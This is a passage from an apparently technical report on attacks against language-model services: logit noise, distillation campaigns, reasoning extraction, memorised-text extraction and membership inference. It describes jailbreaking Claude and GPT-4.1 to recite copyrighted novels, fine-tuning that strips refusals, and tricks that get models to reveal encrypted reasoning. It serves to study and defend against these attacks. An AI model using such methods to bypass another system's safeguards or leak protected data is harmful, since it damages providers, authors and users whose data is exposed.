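A provider could also keep returning scores but make them less exact. Khilar added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise, but she still found the correct width at every noise level she tried, including one where the noise was about as large as the logits. Carlini and colleagues also found that the error in W grew with the noise they added to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage. They used the same noise each time a prompt was repeated so that a caller couldn't average it away. Neither test involved a defence running on a live service. This is common in the field. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate of attacks.

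Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places adds mild noise, with a typical error of about 0.003, and Khilar recovered the width easily with noise three times as large. Rounding to whole numbers raises the typical error to about 0.3, which is still within the range where her method worked. But it also distorts the probabilities badly. For example, 61 and 60 per cent have logarithms of −0.49 and −0.51, which round to 0 and −1, the logarithms of 100 and about 37 per cent. If the toy model is a fair guide, rounding will make the scores nearly useless to honest developers before it hides the width from attackers.

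Storing the model's weights at lower precision doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues compressed Llama-7B to eight bits and then four bits per weight, and recovered the same width with the same number of queries. They had more success adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions. However, this leaves the original columns in place. Redesigning the last layer so that its outputs no longer fit in a low-dimensional space would remove the weakness, but the provider would have to train a new model.

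The simplest control is to return no scores, which most affects developers who need calibrated ones. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers that the model rates at 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. The online shop might use such scores to sort incoming complaints, handling the confident cases automatically and sending the rest to an employee. Without log-probabilities, it could estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. However, it would have to pay for 100 answers to estimate a true probability of 90 per cent with a standard error of three percentage points, even though the provider had already calculated the exact figure.

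Customers also lose a cheap way to monitor the provider. Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt every hour, request a single token and compare its log-probabilities with earlier ones. In tests on five open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. They estimate it would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The text-based test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used to audit Llama endpoints would cost $146 on the same schedule, and it was less sensitive to small changes.

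## Copying a model by training on its answers

A rival that wants a model's abilities can train its own model on the original's answers, without needing the original's parameters. This is called distillation. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is unauthorised when the original model's owner has not agreed to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation more narrowly, including only campaigns that are also covert and on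 an industrial scale. A graduate student who openly trained a small model on a few thousand answers from Anthropic's Claude might breach the company's terms, but her work wouldn't meet that definition.

### What a student learns from text

The student trains on pairs of prompts and teacher's answers. For each answer, the training software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

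loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. A token adds 2.30 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.11 if the probability was 90 per cent.

The formula needs only the teacher's text. Log-probabilities would speed up the copying, because one request would show the probabilities the teacher assigns to "nine", "ten" and "few" instead of a single sampled word. But an attacker can still copy the model's behaviour this way if the provider withholds all log-probabilities.

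Hidden reasoning is valuable because an answer often doesn't show how the teacher reached it. When the online shop's customer asks about her kettle, the assistant replies that she can return it for another nine days. A student trained on this reply learns to write "nine" after this question. The reasoning would show that three weeks is 21 days, the limit is 30 days, and 30 minus 21 is nine. A student trained on those steps can learn a calculation that also works for a kettle bought ten days ago. Reasoning also provides more text to train on. In OpenAI's sample billing record, it made up most of the output.

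Early evidence suggested that these copies were shallow. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that students picked up the teacher's style without its underlying ability, and barely closed the gap with the teacher on tasks unlike those in their training data. The formula helps explain this because it gives every token equal weight, and a chatbot's answer has far more tokens of polite phrasing than tokens that contain the result.

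A student model can do better when it trains on reasoning steps as well as answers, and the steps don't have to be the teacher's own as long as they lead to the right answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs the missing steps in detail from a question, the teacher's answer and, optionally, the provider's summary of the reasoning. Where the real reasoning was available for comparison, the reconstructions overlapped heavily with it. Students that trained on the reconstructions did better in mathematics, science and coding than students that trained on answers and summaries.

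OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw the answers, summaries and tool calls that a customer sees. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it led only when both versions could use the most computation OpenAI tried, and trailed when they had less. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. The company has an interest in that conclusion, so the mixed result is more believable than a clean one. It suggests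 that hiding the reasoning gives a provider some protection, but that a rival can still learn a great deal from what remains visible.

Anthropic is more confident about the danger. It says distillation in its own research greatly improved student models' coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than rivals have collected from Claude. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

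A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, then train the student on those grades through reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The 2023 finding about style doesn't apply to this method, because the student isn't imitating the teacher's text.

### Millions of exchanges, thousands of accounts

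On February 23rd 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

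Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The account is detailed, but Anthropic did not release the records behind it. Anthropic also supports American limits on chip exports to China and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. None of the three companies had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported them.

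Other American companies have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests in one attempt to clone its Gemini model. OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to Computer Weekly.

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. A developer who uses Claude for coding every day could send that many in a few weeks. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account in these campaigns, while a limit of 100 would have frustrated many honest customers.

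Individual campaigns differed widely from the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each one averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, and a limit would have hindered Moonshot more. Later campaigns varied even more. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures for a campaign against OpenAI in July.

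| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude, as reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 in total |
| Alibaba on Claude, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | Under 860 a day |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 in ten days |
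| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24th and 25th | 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | Under 4 in two days |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night. A daily limit could have restricted that, but no usable limit would catch an account that sends four requests in two days. To find such an account, a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

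A limit on each account still determines how many accounts a distiller must obtain. Collecting 16 million exchanges requires 24,000 accounts at 667 exchanges each, and would require 160,000 at 100 each. The limit therefore works only as well as the checks at sign-up, which proxy services get past with false identities and stolen payment cards. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

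### The American government's advice

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. In a memo reported by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6m misleading because it left out the true cost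 of data acquired through distillation.

The agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access.

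Altering answers is the most contentious of these, because it harms any customer whom the provider wrongly suspects. A developer whose request is refused knows something is wrong and can complain, but one who receives a slightly worse answer may build it into her product without noticing. Secretly altering answers also violates the condition for honest service that Zhou and colleagues proposed, which is that outputs must match those of the model in the contract.

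Altering the answers may not work well either. According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. The altered answers would have to pass those checks and still degrade a model trained on them.

Anthropic chose a more open method for Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that when the model's classifiers detect a distillation request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The notice helps distillers adjust by showing them which requests the classifiers caught. But it is much fairer to honest customers, who can rephrase the question or take it to another provider.

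The advisory's chronology contains an error. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies date R1 to early 2025, so neither could have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or got the end date wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

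These problems are a reason not to accept the advisory's more serious claims, such as its claim about the Chinese government's knowledge, without seeing the evidence. They don't show that the campaigns were imaginary, and Anthropic's account of the campaigns doesn't depend on the advisory.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

Some distillers have tried to obtain the hidden reasoning itself, helped by how some providers handle it. These providers send a model's reasoning to the developer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with each later request. According to Tom's Hardware, this saves the provider from storing the text.

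Encryption keeps the block secret from anyone without the key, but the provider's system has the key. The system therefore also has to check that whoever returns a block is entitled to use it, and that the model doesn't repeat the contents in its answer. On September 30th 2026 OpenAI disclosed that people had exploited a gap in these protections by taking encrypted reasoning from one conversation and getting a model in another to write it out. They did this without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

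Academic researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. In their tests, a provider's weaker model revealed the reasoning of a stronger one. After reporting this to the companies, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Protecting a new model therefore also depends on securing the older models that can read its reasoning.

The weakness also threatened customers' privacy. According to The Tribune, one of OpenAI's fixes stops someone who has obtained another user's encrypted reasoning from recovering its contents. Those contents could include whatever the user had told the model, because reasoning often repeats details from the prompt.

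OpenAI first saw the campaign on July 1st. It grew sharply on July 24th and 25th, and OpenAI eventually linked more than 15,000 users to similar prompts. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the activity by July 28th, and attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for that attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also did not say how many attempts succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

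On October 12th, Anthropic described its defences, which now restrict how reasoning moves between accounts and models. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives the details. API accounts opened since August 31st can no longer change certain parts of the earlier context on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protections can't read reasoning from the newer ones. On Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation whose request produced the reasoning can reuse it.

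Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says the classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent and is roughly as robust as the system that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

Finally, Anthropic has made repeated attempts harder. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. Since September 24th it has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. The charges are aimed at attackers who keep trying after being blocked. In September Anthropic described a lab that had sent over 12,000 test requests,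 each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic says that distillers now extract 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than before. This is early evidence from the company's own measurements, and no independent auditor has confirmed it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign would make the defences look more effective than they are. Distillers may also have moved to other providers. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

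Even if the figure is accurate, rivals could still get plenty of material. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 per cent, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as three companies together collected in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. A fall of 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. Exchanges and reasoning tokens are different measures, so this is only a rough guide to scale. But the difference between 90 and 99 per cent is important because Anthropic claims that student models learn a lot from fewer exchanges than rivals have taken.

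In November OpenAI reported results from tests in which automated attackers adapted to its defences. Attempts to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current prompt, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKdiario. It also reports that OpenAI used six models as attackers.

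At those rates, 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning would have produced about 8,600 successes against the old safeguards and 32 against the new ones. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the test, and human attackers may find methods that its automated ones missed. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, weeks after it shut down the July campaign, yet its automated attackers could still extract reasoning more than half the time against the old safeguards. The company says it now acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

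### The dispute over legitimacy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on September 9th. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The American agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation is generally legitimate. They object to distillation without permission and to the fraud that companies allegedly used to carry it out. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between such distillation and standard industry practice.

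Critics reply that American AI companies have little standing to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Digital Applied reports that accusations of hypocrisy divided the AI community after Anthropic's announcement in February, and The Decoder was openly amused that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft. The criticism is a strong answer to the claim that copying a model's abilities is wrong in itself, because if a company may learn from a novelist's books without her consent, it needs to explain why a rival may not learn from its model's answers. But the criticism is a weak defence of the methods in these campaigns, since using stolen payment cards and API keys harms their owners regardless of how Anthropic trained its models.

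The companies also argue that copies are dangerous because they lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a safety classifier is a separate model, and a student can't acquire one by training on the teacher's answers. A rival that mostly collects coding answers will also see few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic's example is GLM-5.3, made by Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). An American government centre judged it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but the judgement doesn't establish how much of that skill came from distillation and how much from Z.AI's own work.

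Endpoint controls are less effective when rivals obtain answers from legitimate accounts. Anthropic says some proxy services secretly save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the logs to AI companies. Those customers were asking real questions and weren't trying to copy the model, so a classifier has no extraction attempt to detect.

Some companies have allegedly used their own customers in the same way. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Customers of a dishonest reseller usually risk getting a cheaper model than they paid for, but Kimi's customers seem to have received a rival's model, and their messages went to a company they had not chosen. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi also passed users' conversations to Claude, and that some of the sessions it saw contained names, email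 addresses and company data. Rules that tie reasoning to one organisation still help, because a saved log contains only what the customer could see.

The defences also burden honest customers. Clubic reports that several developers had to rewrite their software because of Anthropic's new restrictions, and that the company may now charge a customer for a legitimate request that it blocked by mistake. If 0.1 per cent of harmless requests are wrongly flagged, a shop whose assistant handles 100,000 of them a month could have up to 100 blocked. Any charges for those requests would be small, but up to 100 customers would be left without an answer.

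## Training data: extraction and membership inference

Rivals usually collect a model's answers to copy its abilities, but the answers can also contain passages from its training data or show that a particular record was in it. These leaks harm novelists, newspapers and people whose personal details appeared on a web page, most of whom have never used the endpoint.

### What a model can give away

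Extraction means that a model reproduces a memorised training passage for a caller. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) notes that extraction requires memorisation, but callers can't extract everything a model has memorised. Copying from the prompt doesn't count as extraction, for example when a user types in the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it.

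Membership inference estimates whether a given record was in the training data. It doesn't recover the record's text, but it can still cause harm. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

A model can also infer personal traits from what a user writes, even if its training data contains nothing about that user. Suppose the online shop's customer writes that her kettle filled with limescale within a month and that she will bring it back after the school run. The model can guess that she lives in a hard-water area and has young children. It would guess the same about anyone who wrote those words, so deleting her data from the training set wouldn't prevent the inference.

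Three kinds of text illustrate these distinctions: a famous poem such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a private phone number that appears on one web page, and a fact stated on thousands of pages, such as the boiling point of water.

| | Famous poem | Unique phone number | Widely stated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Very likely, because the web holds many copies | Possible, but less likely from a single copy | The model learns the fact without having to store any one page's wording |
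| Extraction | The model recites lines that the caller did not supply | The model gives the right number for the right person | Stating the fact is not extraction, but reproducing a long passage from one page is |
| Membership inference | Easy for the poem, nearly impossible for one particular copy | The clearest case, because the model has few other ways to know the number | Knowing the fact says almost nothing about any one page |

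The phone number is the most serious privacy case and the easiest to misjudge, because a model asked for someone's number may make up a plausible one, which leaks nothing about that person. The poem is not secret, but if it were under copyright, a publisher might still object to the model reproducing it.

### Why some passages come out

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in the text more probable after the tokens before it. A passage that appears 1,000 times gets 1,000 such adjustments, while most passages get only a few. Larger models also have more capacity to store exact wording. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found that extractable memorisation consistently increases with repetition and model size. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also lists duplication among the known causes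 of memorisation.

Repetition only partly explains why some passages are easier to extract. Liu and colleagues found that the most extractable passages fit two profiles. Some were simple and repetitive, such as form emails and standard notices. Others were so distinctive that few continuations were plausible once the model had seen the beginning. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, extraction rates were also higher for code and books than for other kinds of text.

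Whether a memorised passage actually appears depends on chance, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₗ

Here pₜ is the probability of the passage's token at position t, given everything before it, and l is the passage's length. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 14.3 per cent chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* when given the text just before it. If the passage was 50 tokens long, the usual length in such tests, the model gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 96 per cent.

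Researchers call this measure probabilistic extraction. It can detect extractable text that the older method misses. The older method takes the most likely token at every step and checks whether the result matches. In the *Gatsby* case, that method recorded a failure because the most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, but a caller who sampled normally would have received the exact text about once in seven attempts.

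A caller can also try repeatedly. If one sample yields the passage with probability p, it fails to appear with probability 1 − p. It fails to appear in n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one success in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, 100 samples give a 9.5 per cent chance of success, 1,000 give 63 per cent, and about 2,300 give 90 per cent. The *Gatsby* passage would take 15 samples for a 90 per cent chance. The formula assumes that the provider doesn't change the probability or block the caller during sampling.

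### When a match is evidence

A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. For example, a model could complete the phrase "Thank you for your" from an email it had never seen. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the model's training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and tested whether it produced the next 10 or 50.

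| Length of continuation | Reproduced exactly, training passages | False positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, it could account for almost none, and the single later passage that produced the 0.04 per cent turned out to contain text the model had seen.

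A ten-digit phone number is too short to meet the 50-token rule, yet reproducing one correctly is strong evidence of memorization, since nobody could guess it. Comparing a passage with similar text that the model never saw avoids this problem, because it measures predictability directly instead of using length as a substitute. For example, a researcher could compare the probability the model assigns to the real number with those it assigns to thousands of made-up ones.

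The same method shows how much memorised text a caller could not practically extract. Cooper and colleagues used a more recent Dan Brown novel to find the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to prose it had not seen. They then counted the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* to which the model gave a higher probability. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book. However, a caller who prompted it with text from the book and made 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word.

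The gap comes from very small probabilities. Across the books tested, the threshold for memorisation was a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage. Even at the upper end of that range, a caller would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the passage. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage may matter in a copyright case about what the model contains, but it poses no threat at an endpoint.

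These comparisons require suitable unseen text, which is hard to find. The researchers paired *The Hunger Games* with a recent book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, but had to remove its repeated quotations from "The Raven" before using it as a control. The Sherlock Holmes stories can have no perfect match because Arthur Conan Doyle is no longer alive to write new ones.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

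In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues were the first to demonstrate training data extraction from a large language model. They extracted hundreds of exact training sequences from GPT-2, including rare and sensitive text, using only its outputs. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, and OpenAI had not trained it to refuse.

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's conversational training of ChatGPT had hidden memorised text without removing it. ChatGPT rarely recited its training data in normal use, but an unusual prompt disrupted its conversational behaviour and made it emit training text at about 150 times the normal rate. The researchers did not know what was in OpenAI's training set, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with public text that the company had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

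Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested whether whole books could be extracted from commercial models. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tried four models on 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in America. The only text they supplied from each book was a short passage from its opening. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and in the right order. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

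| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost after any jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. Claude also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

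The results are good evidence that the models had memorised these books. A 6,000-word match could not be a coincidence, and no model could continue a novel published on July 31st 2025, after all four had finished training. But the books are not typical, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of the book. They also adjusted the settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised.

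GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after producing about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what the model's parameters contain.

The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, by which time the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, and this study can't show how those behave. Some evidence suggests that memorisation persists in more recent models. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions almost word for word.

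Few people would spend $120 extracting a novel that costs much less in a shop, so the studies matter more for copyright cases than for piracy. According to Ahmed and colleagues, American courts found in two judgments that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could output substantial copies of their work. A German court found that both a model's output and the text memorised inside it can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when the study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared.

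### A dispute over fine-tuned models

A customer who can fine-tune a provider's model has another way to extract memorised text, because fine-tuning can undo the training that taught the model to refuse. In 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, makes a much larger claim. It reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, after being fine-tuned on some books, could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book that was not in the fine-tuning set.

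Cooper argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. It counts any match of five consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table". The researchers also generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, and credited a match from any of them. Each prompt contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, half as long as the original and in the same order, which could reveal some of the wording. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more between the prompt and the matches, but shorter hints remained. Cooper also says they did not run the same test on books the models could not have seen.

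Cooper has a stake in the argument as the author of competing measures and a co-author of the study of production models. But the objection to five-word matches is convincing, since the Wikipedia test produced many false positives even at 10 tokens, or about seven words. The 85 to 90 per cent figure isn't reliable without a control. Cooper accepts other results in the same paper, including continuous passages of hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning therefore plausibly exposes a great deal of memorised text, but this figure doesn't establish how much.

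### Measuring the worst case at an endpoint

A provider that tests its own model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings may miss passages that a more persistent caller would find. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure meant to cover the best possible attack. An endpoint has b bits of protection for passages of a given length if the most exposed passage takes at least 2ᵇ expected queries to extract. If its highest probability in a single attempt is p, then:

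b = −log₂ p

A probability of one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. A passage that the model always produces gives zero.

The rank of each correct token in the model's list limits how probable a caller can make a passage. In the softmax example, "nine", "ten" and "few" had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Many APIs let callers raise the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, and restrict the draw to the few most likely tokens. With ideal settings, a caller could make all three words equally likely, so "few" would come up a third of the time instead of 9 per cent. No settings could do better, because two other tokens always rank above it. A token of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, and the limit for a passage is the product of its tokens' limits. A passage of two tokens with ranks 2 and 3 could therefore come up at most one time in six.

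No real caller could reach this limit reliably, because they would need to know the right token's rank in advance to choose the perfect settings. The measure is pessimistic by design, which makes it useful to a provider that wants to know what it has ruled out. How much a caller can extract also depends on the sampling settings. Liu and colleagues tested 50-token passages of web text on Llama-3.1-8B, allowing only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. The share they could extract levelled off at about 1.5 per cent, even with 100,000 attempts, because every other passage contained at least one token outside the top 40, which the software would never pick. They report that OpenAI doesn't let callers of GPT-5 change the temperature or the number of candidate tokens, while Anthropic allows some control.

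They also tested defences on passages from a collection of books, counting a passage as extractable if it took no more than about 4.3 billion expected queries (a budget of 32 bits). By this measure, 20 per cent of passages were extractable from the original Llama model. Instruction training and further training against verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4 per cent, and adding limits on API access reduced it to 0.03 per cent. At 1,000 queries a second, 4.3 billion queries for one passage would take 50 days, so the 20 per cent figure greatly overstates what an ordinary caller could get. All the experiments used open models that the researchers ran themselves, and the measure leaves out filters or monitoring that live services may add.

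### Membership inference as a statistical test

Suppose someone wants to know whether a customer's complaint was among the letters that a company used to fine-tune a model. The best test compares two explanations of how the model treats the letter:

Λ = P(score | the letter was in the training data) / P(score | it was not)

This is a likelihood ratio. The score might be the model's average loss per token on the letter, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. A ratio well above one is evidence that the letter was in the training data. No other test based on the same score identifies more members at a given false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

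The two probabilities are hard to find. The usual method is to train many similar models, known as shadow or reference models, half of them with the letter and half without, and record each model's loss on the letter. Suppose that the losses form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the average is 2.0 for models trained on the letter and 2.4 for the others. If the real model's loss is 2.1, that result is about 2.7 times as likely if the letter was in its training data as if it was not. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this test would identify about 37 per cent of training-set members.

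Now suppose the letter was one of billions of training documents and the model was trained on it only once. The averages might then be 2.38 and 2.40, and a score of 2.1 would give a ratio of only 1.16. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test would identify 1.3 per cent of members, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

Experiments on real pretraining data are closer to the second case. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. The paper attributes this partly to models training on enormous datasets and processing most of the text only once or a few times, and partly to overlap between text in the training data and text outside it. A news article may be absent from the training data while dozens of pages that quote it are present, so a model can predict most of an article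 it wasn't trained on.

Stronger tests have done somewhat better, but they are very expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models on web text and could detect membership, but their tests usually scored a random member above a random non-member less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. To test a leading commercial model this way, an outsider would have to train comparable models, which would cost more than almost any single record could be worth. Many endpoints also return no log-probabilities, so the outsider could not calculate a precise score.

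Some earlier attacks had looked much more successful because researchers often took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. The two groups therefore differed in date as well as membership, so a rule that flagged any article mentioning a recent election as a non-member would score well without querying the model. When Duan and colleagues removed such differences by drawing both groups from the same source, most of the apparent success disappeared.

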